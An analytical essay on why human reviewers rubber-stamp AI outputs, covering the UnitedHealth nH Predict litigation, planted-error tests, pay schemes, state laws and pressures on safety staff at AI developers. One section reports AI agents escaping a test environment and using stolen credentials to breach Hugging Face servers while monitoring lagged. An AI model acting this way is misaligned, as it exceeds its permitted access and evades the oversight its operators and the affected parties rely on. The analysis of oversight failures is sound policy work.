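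The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. One case manager had 27 patients, and the algorithm predicted 17 days for one of them. If it had predicted 17 days for all 27, the total would have been 459 days, and the 1 per cent margin would have been less than five days. One patient who needed an extra week would have exceeded that margin unless others left early. The 2023 target also counted patients who soon returned to hospital, so a failed recovery could help a case manager meet it.

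Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. Other former employees told Ross and Herman that managers questioned attempts to extend a stay and asked whether employees who kept trying needed retraining. When a patient appealed against a denial, managers wanted to know why the patient had not been ready to go home. They treated appeals as a sign that the case manager had not prepared the discharge well enough, even though a successful appeal could have shown that the case manager should have asked for more time.

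Case managers also told Ross and Herman that the company's doctors refused most requests for longer stays. In 2021 staff complained that doctors had ended payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one of the doctors "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A case manager who expects a refusal has even less reason to risk asking.

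UnitedHealth rejects this account. It says that medical directors make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules and that nH Predict only helps families and care providers plan. A spokesperson said that the 1 per cent target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and did not apply to the care of individual patients. The company therefore disputes how the target worked, but not that it existed. Ross and Herman spoke to only a handful of former employees, most of them anonymous. Several found the algorithm useful, and one supported it because most patients want to go home and face fewer infections there.

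Families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The company told Healthcare Dive that the lawsuit "has no merit". A judge dismissed several claims but allowed the families to argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

The lawsuit may produce better evidence on how overriding the algorithm affected staff. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations on this type of care. The records go back to November 2017, so they cover the years before and after the company started using nH Predict. UnitedHealth must also produce documents from its internal AI review board, but not the algorithm's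 source code. The company had objected that some requests relied on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, a question the court left for later.

The order also cites a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital treatment more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The rise could have come from staff going along with the algorithm or from a stricter coverage policy.

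Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, corrects a widely shared claim that the algorithm has an error rate of 90 per cent. The figure comes from the families' complaint, which alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be much lower. The 0.2 per cent figure matters more for a reviewer's incentives. If missed errors came to light only through appeals, and *d* was therefore 0.002, the penalty in the earlier example would have to be about 1,100 hours of work, or more than half a year, for checking to be worth the reviewer's time.

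Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the families until 31 December 2026 to seek permission to sue on behalf of other patients, and expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. In August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence against paying back part of patients' premiums (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

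### Blame and the moral crumple zone

If reviewers go along with AI because they face too few consequences for missing errors, holding them personally responsible could help, but it could also leave them with blame they don't deserve. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for something they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

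In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that sets in when a car mostly drives itself. The driver was partly to blame, but Uber had given one person a job that people are known to do badly. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but did charge the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

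Blame can make reviewers more careful if they can find errors. In the first example, a penalty ten times as high would raise the average saving from a check from 0.64 to 7.84 minutes, far more than the two minutes it takes. But if the system were so opaque that a check found only one error in 20, a check would save less than half a minute even with the higher penalty, and the reviewer would take the blame without having a reason to look. Users of AI agents may be in this position. Mitchell and colleagues observe that guidelines and on-screen messages tell users to audit outputs and double-check for mistakes, but that the tools for doing this well are virtually absent.

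A common objection to personal blame is that frightened reviewers will override too often. Whether they do should depend on which mistakes they expect to pay for. Let *r* be the chance, in the reviewer's own estimate, that the AI is wrong in the case at hand. A self-interested reviewer overrides if

*r* × *A* > (1 − *r*) × *B* + *k*

where *A* is the expected penalty for approving a wrong output, *B* the expected penalty for rejecting a right one and *k* again the cost of overriding, here ten minutes.

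| Penalty for a wrong approval (*A*) | Penalty for a wrong override (*B*) | The reviewer overrides if the AI seems at least this likely to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | none | 20% |
| 500 minutes | none | 2% |
| 500 minutes | 500 minutes | 51% |
| 50 minutes | 500 minutes | 93% |

The objection holds for the second row, where a reviewer who is penalized heavily for wrong approvals and not at all for wrong overrides will reject almost anything doubtful. In the last row, the reviewer follows the AI unless it is almost certainly wrong. The former employees' account of naviHealth resembles the last row, because an extended stay immediately affected a case manager's figures, while a patient sent home too early might never appeal.

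Experiments with mock jurors suggest that people who disagree with an AI can expect more blame. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults in 2021 to judge doctors in invented malpractice cases. When an AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more leniently than those who rejected it. Doctors who rejected an AI's advice to depart from standard care got no similar protection. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI had detected it. Real courts and employers may judge differently, but a doctor who expects such reactions has a reason to agree with the AI even when in doubt.

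### Overrides in practice

Outside the laboratory, people often override automated advice, sometimes without thinking. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts in hospital prescribing software. Many alerts are irrelevant to the patient, so most of these overrides may have been correct. But overriding an alert is also the quickest way to continue prescribing. Someone who wants to save effort will dismiss a warning that interrupts the work and accept a recommendation that finishes it, so the same motive can produce a very high or a very low override rate.

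People with real authority over a decision also tend to override too much. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, and reported in 2018 that managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner. In a 2023 study of US bail judges by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, 90 per cent of the judges who overrode an algorithm's recommendations did worse than the algorithm would have done, while the rest did better. Making overrides harder would have improved most of these judges' decisions but suppressed the useful corrections of the few who were good at it.

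The best field evidence that reviewers can catch an AI's mistakes comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. In a 2020 study, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override required a supervisor's approval. Staff had other information, such as what the caller had told them, that could make a wrong score look odd. They were also making decisions about a possibly endangered child, so many probably had a stronger motive to check the score than any penalty could provide.

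## Pay, workload and testing arrangements that keep reviewers careful

A deployer can encourage careful review by making careless approvals have worse consequences for reviewers or by reducing the effort that checking takes. Reviewers can game most of these arrangements, and so can deployers that only need the review to appear careful.

### Planted errors

A planted error is a known mistake that the deployer adds to the reviewer's queue and removes before it can do harm. The deployer learns of every planted error a reviewer misses, whereas many missed real errors are never discovered.

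In the earlier effort example, a two-minute check saved the reviewer only 0.64 minutes on average, a net loss of 1.36 minutes. Suppose that 5 per cent of cases now contain a planted error, that a careful check finds 80 per cent of these, and that the reviewer loses *M* minutes of work for each one missed. Each check then saves an extra 0.05 × 0.8 × *M*, or 0.04 × *M*, minutes on average, so checking is worthwhile once *M* exceeds 34. The 500-minute penalty for a real error was not enough because the reviewer was penalised for only one missed error in ten. The calculation for planted errors assumes that a message identifies the error as soon as the reviewer rejects it, so the reviewer does not have to spend ten minutes justifying the override.

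This incentive hardly weakens as the AI improves. Even if the AI made no real errors, a penalty of just over 50 minutes would be enough to maintain it. Planted errors also discourage reviewers from keeping quiet about mistakes they notice, since any of those mistakes could be planted. With five planted errors for every two real ones, a self-interested reviewer would report an error even if justifying a real override took up to 135 minutes, compared with 50 before. Both effects depend on reviewers being unable to tell planted errors from real ones.

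Airports have used this method for years. Threat image projection software adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Detection rose at airports that adopted the software, according to research cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), but performance data are classified, so outsiders cannot check how large the benefit is.

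Becker and colleagues had students search for rare letters on a screen. Planted targets raised detection from 68.7 to 74.4 per cent in one experiment, but most of the gain came from the letter that appeared in 80 per cent of the planted cases. Detection of the other letter rose by only three percentage points, which could have been chance. If the same holds for AI outputs, planting only wrong names and dates will lead reviewers to look mainly for those errors.

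Screeners can also learn to recognise test images instead of looking for threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. The screeners found 34 per cent of the images unrealistic, for example because a weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay where no terrorist would hide it. They found 65 per cent unrealistic when the threat was projected onto loose items in a tray, but 8 per cent when it was projected onto a bag. The airport's detection rate of 88 per cent may therefore overstate how well its screeners would find a real bomb.

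The best trial with AI outputs appears in Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). In it, 167 security analysts sorted emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Microsoft's AI agent had classified the original emails perfectly, so Bono planted errors by reversing some of its verdicts and writing plausible explanations for them. Each analyst's queue of 25 emails included one malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46 per cent of these malicious emails, while analysts without AI missed 17 per cent.

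The analysts had some reason to trust the agent, since Bono had told them that its "not malicious" verdicts were 95 per cent correct. Seeing the verdicts also cut false alarms on harmless emails from 35 to 14 per cent. Bono concludes that people should not review emails the agent has cleared, because reviewers mostly agree with it. But the analysts still caught more than half of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, and without human review all of them would get through. Whether catching them is worth the analysts' time depends on how often the agent makes this mistake and how much damage one malicious email does.

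Planting errors that test reviewers well takes work. For *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI scores for teaching videos, researchers altered 26 scores by at least two points each and first checked that an expert could verify every error from the video. A deployer can make its detection rate look good by planting obvious mistakes, so someone independent should choose the errors.

### Bonuses for accuracy

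Paying reviewers a bonus for accuracy requires right answers to compare with theirs, and in most jobs nobody knows them at the time. A deployer might use agreement with the AI or the absence of appeals as a substitute, but the bonus would then reward approvals.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show why ordinary pay for correct answers encourages people to lean on the AI. Let *P*(AI) and *P*(H) be the chances that the AI and the person are right, *λ* the person's cost of working out the answer, *γ* the reward for a correct answer and *β* the penalty for a wrong one. A self-interested person accepts the AI's answer if

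*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − *λ* / (*γ* + *β*)

If effort costs a reviewer the equivalent of one penny, a correct answer earns six pence and a wrong one carries no penalty, the last term is about 17 percentage points. A reviewer who could be right 75 per cent of the time would then accept the answer of an AI that is right only 60 per cent of the time. In theory, the distortion disappears if reviewers receive a bonus of *λ* / *P*(H), here 1.3 pence, for each correct answer they work out independently.

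Holstein and colleagues tested three pay schemes on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned six pence per correct answer. A second earned three pence per correct answer, plus a three-pence bonus if they hadn't accepted the AI's suggestion. The third group's bonus was six pence, but it was available only when the AI's confidence was low.

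| | Ordinary pay | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer accepted | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses changed what people clicked far more than they changed their accuracy. Many participants chose to answer for themselves and then gave the AI's answer, and some admitted doing so for the bonus. With groups of 60, chance alone could normally easily explain such small overall differences in accuracy, and the paper's very low p-values probably depend on how it weighted the participants. The gain on images where people tend to beat the AI is more promising. To use such bonuses in an office, a deployer would need an AI with reliable confidence scores.

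A larger bonus did no better in a Google DeepMind study. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check AI-written sentences for factual errors and offered to double their hourly pay if they were right at least 80 per cent of the time. The researchers concentrated on sentences their AI fact-checker was unsure about. Without the fact-checker's help, accuracy was 67.3 per cent with no bonus and 68.9 per cent with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict relied on it too much even with the bonus. Average accuracy was well below 80 per cent, so many participants may have thought the bonus was out of reach. They may also have been unable to do better for any amount of money.

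### Workload caps, breaks and rotation

If a proper check takes four minutes, a reviewer can do 15 an hour. A cap at that level keeps careful reviewers from falling behind and adds reviewing capacity, which mattered at least as much as the choice of cases in Turan's simulation. But a cap doesn't give reviewers a reason to use the time, and they can still glance at each case and then do something else. Deployers can also get around a cap by counting a batch of 50 decisions as one case or by letting the software approve more cases without review.

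The evidence on breaks is less clear than the old radar experiments suggest. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a literature review, calls the findings on how long people can work without a break apparently contradictory. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that specialists reading mammograms mostly got better as a session went on. Unlike a radar signal, a mammogram stays available for as long as the reader needs it. Specialists may also care more about finding a cancer than volunteers in a radar experiment care about spotting a dot on a screen. Breaks are therefore likely to matter more for people who watch an AI agent act in real time than for reviewers who work through files at their own pace.

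Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. The second kind of rotation also preserves the skill a reviewer needs to recognise a mistake, but it uses up some of the time the AI was supposed to save the deployer.

### Judging first and giving reasons

Reviewers who record their own answer before seeing the AI's cannot simply copy it. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. In their own study, showing people search results and selected evidence, but not the AI's verdict, helped most. Accuracy on difficult sentences rose from 67.3 to 73.3 per cent, with no sign of over-reliance. The benefit disappeared in a later round with more practised participants, who did about as well without help.

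Reviewers who must judge each case before seeing the AI's answer have to do the whole job themselves, so the deployer saves little labour. A hurried reviewer can also enter a guess and then switch to the AI's answer. Planting errors in the AI's answers can expose this habit, because the log will record the reviewer repeatedly changing right answers to wrong ones.

Many systems ask for a written reason only when the reviewer overrides the AI, which makes approval easier. Requiring a reason for approvals as well removes that difference. This would do little to make reviewers check a case, but those who had seen an error would be less likely to keep quiet. In a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people who expected to have to justify their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation-bias errors. In an office, reviewers soon fall back on stock phrases,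 and they can paste in the AI's own explanation. A reason would be harder to fake if it had to include one fact from the file that the AI did not mention.

### A second reviewer

Two people who each catch 80 per cent of errors should together miss 4 per cent, if they work independently and are equally careful. According to Becker and colleagues, one study of visual search found that a second searcher reduced the tendency to miss rare targets, while another found that it did not.

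A second reviewer can weaken the first one's incentive to check. In the version of the effort example where three in ten missed errors are traced to the reviewer, someone working alone checks every case and misses four of the 20 errors in 1,000 decisions. If a colleague who catches 80 per cent of errors is added, most of the first reviewer's misses no longer have consequences, and the expected penalty for letting an error through falls from 150 minutes to 30. A check then saves the first reviewer 0.32 minutes instead of 2.24, so they stop checking. The colleague still misses four errors, so the deployer pays a second salary without catching any more.

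More errors can get through if neither reviewer knows whether the other is checking. If both make the same calculation, they reach a balance when each checks one case in eight. Each then catches 10 per cent of the errors, just enough to make the other indifferent between checking and not checking. About 16 of the 20 errors get through, four times as many as with one reviewer. Real colleagues would probably do better, because many care about the outcome or can agree who checks what.

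A deployer can avoid much of this by using the second reviewer to test the first. Suppose that one in ten missed errors would otherwise be traced to the first reviewer, and that the second reviewer rechecks a random 30 per cent of cases without seeing the first decision. If the deployer penalises errors found this way as heavily as any others, the chance that a miss is traced rises from 10 to about 32 per cent. That exceeds the 27 per cent needed to make checking worthwhile for the first reviewer, at less than a third of the cost of full double review. Planted errors could give the second reviewer a reason to be careful too.

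### Reviewers who gain from approval

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody should oversee an AI whose output they benefit from approving, and that employers should drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. naviHealth's target for length of stay is an example. Moving reviewers into a compliance department formally separates the roles, but it achieves little if the department's head earns a bonus for the same savings. An outside reviewing firm paid per case also has an incentive to rush.

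Separation can also make the work duller. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or make sure borderline cases got a fair grade. Reviewers who only approve other people's cases may lose interest and expertise, so a deployer could let them handle some cases from start to finish, as long as they do not approve their own.

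### What a regulator can measure

A regulator can easily ask for override rates and time per case. Asking for detection rates on planted errors takes more effort. Each hypothetical reviewer in the table handles 1,000 real cases, 20 of which are wrong, plus some planted cases.

| Reviewer | Override rate on real cases | Time per case | Planted errors caught | Real errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
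| Checks carefully | 1.6% | 120 seconds | 80% | 16 |
| Experienced and quick | 1.6% | 30 seconds | 80% | 16 |
| Leaves each file open and rejects 16 at random | 1.6% | 120 seconds | 2% | 0 |
| Has learned to recognise planted errors | 0.1% | 20 seconds | 95% | 1 |

The override rate does not distinguish the careful reviewer from the one who rejects cases at random, and the planted-error score ranks the second-worst reviewer first. Time per case makes the experienced reviewer look careless. Time was also a poor guide in Bono's trial, where analysts took roughly the same time overall with or without the AI's verdicts, but those who saw the verdicts missed far more of the malicious emails that the agent had supposedly cleared. The measures are harder to game when used together, especially if someone also rechecks a random sample of real cases. Rechecking is expensive when errors are rare. If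 2% of cases contain errors, for example, a sample of 1,000 will include only about 20 of them.

Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for changes over time, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people will adapt to whatever their employer measures.

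*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists and empirical tests. A checklist might cover whether overseers have had training and whether the system has a stop button. It is inexpensive, but a deployer can tick every box while its reviewers miss most errors. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time, and testers measure whether they detect errors and step in correctly. This requires specialists, and the results may not hold in another workplace or after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and adding a test if the results are unclear.

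That order favors deployers with good paperwork. A regulator could instead choose some deployers for testing at random, regardless of their checklists. The test conditions also matter. Testing rested reviewers who know an inspector is watching shows what they can do, but not what they do on a Friday afternoon with 200 cases left. Planting errors in the ordinary queue comes closer to measuring that.

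Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, want companies that use AI agents for their own research to report to the US government the share of planted flaws that get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. US clinical laboratories already have to take a similar test, in which they process samples without knowing the correct results. AI companies have let outsiders test their automated monitors in this way, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

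### Laws on human review of insurance denials

US states have gone further than most governments in requiring a person to review individual decisions. Nine states had laws on AI in health insurance coverage decisions in April 2026, according to a count cited by Digital Health Insights (2026). Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven laws enacted this year.

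- Arizona's HB 2175, in effect since July 2026, requires a medical director to review and sign each denial personally, according to the claims-management company Enlyte.
- Washington's SB 5395, in effect since June 2026, lets only licensed health professionals refuse advance approval on medical grounds. They must consider the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, as PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* explains.
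- Georgia's SB 544 will prohibit denials by AI without a licensed provider's review and approval from January 2027, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

Reviewers can easily sign off in bulk, as Cigna's doctors did, and PYMNTS notes that many state bills do not specify how thorough the review must be. Compliance with Washington's wording is easier to check, because a sample of files should show whether the reviewer considered anything specific to the patient. Washington's insurers must also report what percentage of their denials AI assisted, according to the National Law Review (2026), but that figure doesn't measure the quality of the human review. Holland & Knight describe another new state law, which lets the insurance commissioner investigate insurers whose denials rise significantly. That law is harder to satisfy with a signature, but a careless insurer with a steady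 denial rate would escape notice.

There is little evidence that the human-review laws are being enforced. State insurance or health departments oversee compliance (Darch, *New Sheriff in Town?*, 2026), but published penalties are hard to find, and several of the laws are only months old. The law firm Clark Hill treats a settlement with the insurer GEICO as a warning to companies that use AI, but that case appears to have concerned cancelled coverage rather than denied claims. So far, patients' lawsuits have put more visible pressure on health insurers than regulators have. In the UnitedHealth case, the judge excused the families from first completing Medicare's appeals process because the delay could cause irreparable harm (Kansas Legislative Research Department, *Briefing Book 2026*, 2026).

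State laws also leave out many patients, since states cannot regulate health plans that employers fund themselves. Federal policy could limit these laws further. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes a Trump administration proposal for Congress to override many state AI laws. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* warns that an executive order could already weaken enforcement of these laws.

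## Safety staff who check their own employer's models

Safety staff at an AI developer can catch a fault before it reaches millions of people, but many of them own shares in the company that wants to sell the model.

### From test result to release decision

Suppose a tester finds that a new model can guide an amateur through breaking into a company's network. The tester writes up the result, a manager decides how to present it to the people planning the launch, and executives choose whether to release the model, fix it or order more tests.

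Executives gain most from an early launch, through revenue, new investment and a lead over competitors. The manager has a launch date to meet and may hope for promotion. The tester gains less from the launch, but has written a report that could delay the work of hundreds of colleagues. The manager can ask for more evidence, or describe the result as something that happened only under unusual conditions. Either response may be sound judgement, because many test results are ambiguous, but it also helps the manager meet the date. If the tester, the manager and one executive each pass on a warning without softening it four times out of five, only about half of all warnings get through all three unsoftened.

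Safety staff get little credit for a good warning. If the company delays the launch and repairs the fault, nothing bad happens, so colleagues notice the delay but cannot easily tell whether the warning was a false alarm.

Shares lose value if a launch slips, but also if a model causes a scandal. An employee who thinks only of money would report a fault if

*p* × *D* × *S* > *w* × *S* + *r* × *U*

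where *S* is the value of the employee's shares and *U* the unvested part, which the employee forfeits on leaving. The chance that the fault causes a scandal is *p*, and *D* is the share of the company's value that a scandal would destroy. Reporting leads to a delay that costs a share *w* of the company's value, and to the employee's dismissal with probability *r*.

Suppose a scandal would destroy 10 per cent of the company's value, and the delay caused by reporting a fault would destroy 0.5 per cent. With no risk of dismissal, the employee reports any fault that has more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a scandal, however many shares the employee owns. If half of the shares are unvested and reporting carries a 2 per cent risk of dismissal, the threshold rises to 15 per cent. If the risk of dismissal is 5 per cent, the threshold is 30 per cent. In this example, fear of losing unvested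 shares deters reporting more than the wish for a higher share price does.

The formula leaves out harm that the company never has to pay for. It also leaves out conscience, although many safety researchers chose the work because they worry about such harm. Specialists can also often find another job, which makes dismissal less frightening. But a delay costs colleagues money. If one person's report caused a delay that lowered the share price by 0.5%, a thousand colleagues with $2 million each in shares would together lose $10 million on paper.

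### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

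OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI tests checkpoints, versions of a model that it then continues to develop. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

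Automation is a reasonable answer where testers already know what to look for, because software can put thousands of prepared questions to a model overnight. It helps less with dangers that nobody has thought of. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some tests are also inherently slow, such as fine-tuning tests, in which testers train a model further to see how dangerous a determined user could make it. The Decoder found that OpenAI's safety report on its o3-mini model mentioned a fine-tuning result only for the older GPT-4o.

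A short test period also creates much more resistance to reports of faults, because fixing them is more likely to delay the launch. Suppose a fault takes three weeks to fix. If testing starts six months before the launch and a tester finds the fault in the second month, the fix delays nothing, but if testing starts one week before, the same fault delays the launch by at least two weeks. By then the company may already have briefed customers and booked computing capacity.

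Outsiders can rarely check how much time testers had. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It does not require them to disclose how many days testing lasted.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Launch pressure can also affect how safely a company runs its tests. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development, in search of information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

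Months earlier, two employees had emailed executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The New York Times saw the messages, and The Straits Times republished its report as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The two employees said that no extra security measures followed, according to a passage that the AI critic Gary Marcus reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

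The company had a later chance to step in. OpenAI acknowledged in its own report that it had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has channels for reporting them. He added that it had slowed some of its research and needed to improve faster, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report. The same summary reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed cases in which their systems left test environments and attacked other computers.

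Better monitoring might well have helped. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI replayed the incident in October with new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The replay was an easier test than the original incident, because OpenAI already knew what had happened.

In this case the warning reached the top of the company intact, and the company kept to its schedule anyway. But this is a single case, and it became public because a breach followed. Nobody outside the company knows how many warnings OpenAI's executives acted on, or how many they ignored without consequence.

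### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

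The researchers answered on 8 October in separate social media posts and in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni).

| Researcher | Relevant work | The researcher's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the breach | OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He says he followed the policies as they stood while the company was still writing them. |
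| Balesni | Agreements between companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring | He removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before its short-term interests. |
| Wang | Co-leader of the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had permission for recruiting work, and the IT department failed to remove the access when she asked. She reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes. |

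OpenAI disputes this version. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It has not published details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the breach.

Later reports pointed to a different outsider, Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at the research group Redwood Research. Constantin reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with him. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs. They deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. They also deny being the source of an article in The Information about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and say the article undermined their own work.

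The public evidence does not settle who is right. Disappearing messages are a common privacy setting, but they prevent an employer from checking what someone shared. OpenAI had reason to worry about secrets, since the dismissals followed the arrest of one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. But two of the three dismissed researchers had just helped investigate an embarrassing failure, and the company could have used its information rules as a pretext to punish them. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that the company had seldom enforced.

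The effect on other staff depends less on who is right than on whether employees know what is allowed. If they don't, they are safest avoiding outside experts and awkward emails altogether. In the earlier example, a rise in the perceived risk of dismissal from 2 to 5 per cent doubles the threshold at which a self-interested employee reports a fault. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, which would help even if the dismissals were justified.

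Other signs suggest that OpenAI's staff are not easily silenced. According to the letter, 394 employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. But signing alongside hundreds of colleagues is much less risky than sending a critical email alone. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but in mid-November the company announced an agreement that makes METR an embedded evaluator.

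Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the researchers had shared and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes more broadly that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

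### The exit agreements of 2024

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a safety document with outside researchers after removing sensitive parts, and that a memo he had sent the board about weak security had counted against him. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

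In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned and complained that the company was putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* later applied the phrase to the shortened tests. The week Leike resigned, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity at stake made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

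Such an agreement creates a much stronger incentive than the ordinary risk of dismissal, because it puts at stake all the equity a person has already earned and still applies after they leave. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, bearing his signature, that gave the company the power to take it back. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise. It also changed its rules so that former employees could sell as much of their equity as current staff in company-organised sales, because shares in a private company are hard to sell any other way. Anthropic released some former employees from similar promises in July 2024.

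The changes removed the threat to vested equity. Unvested equity still disappears on dismissal, as it does at most technology companies.
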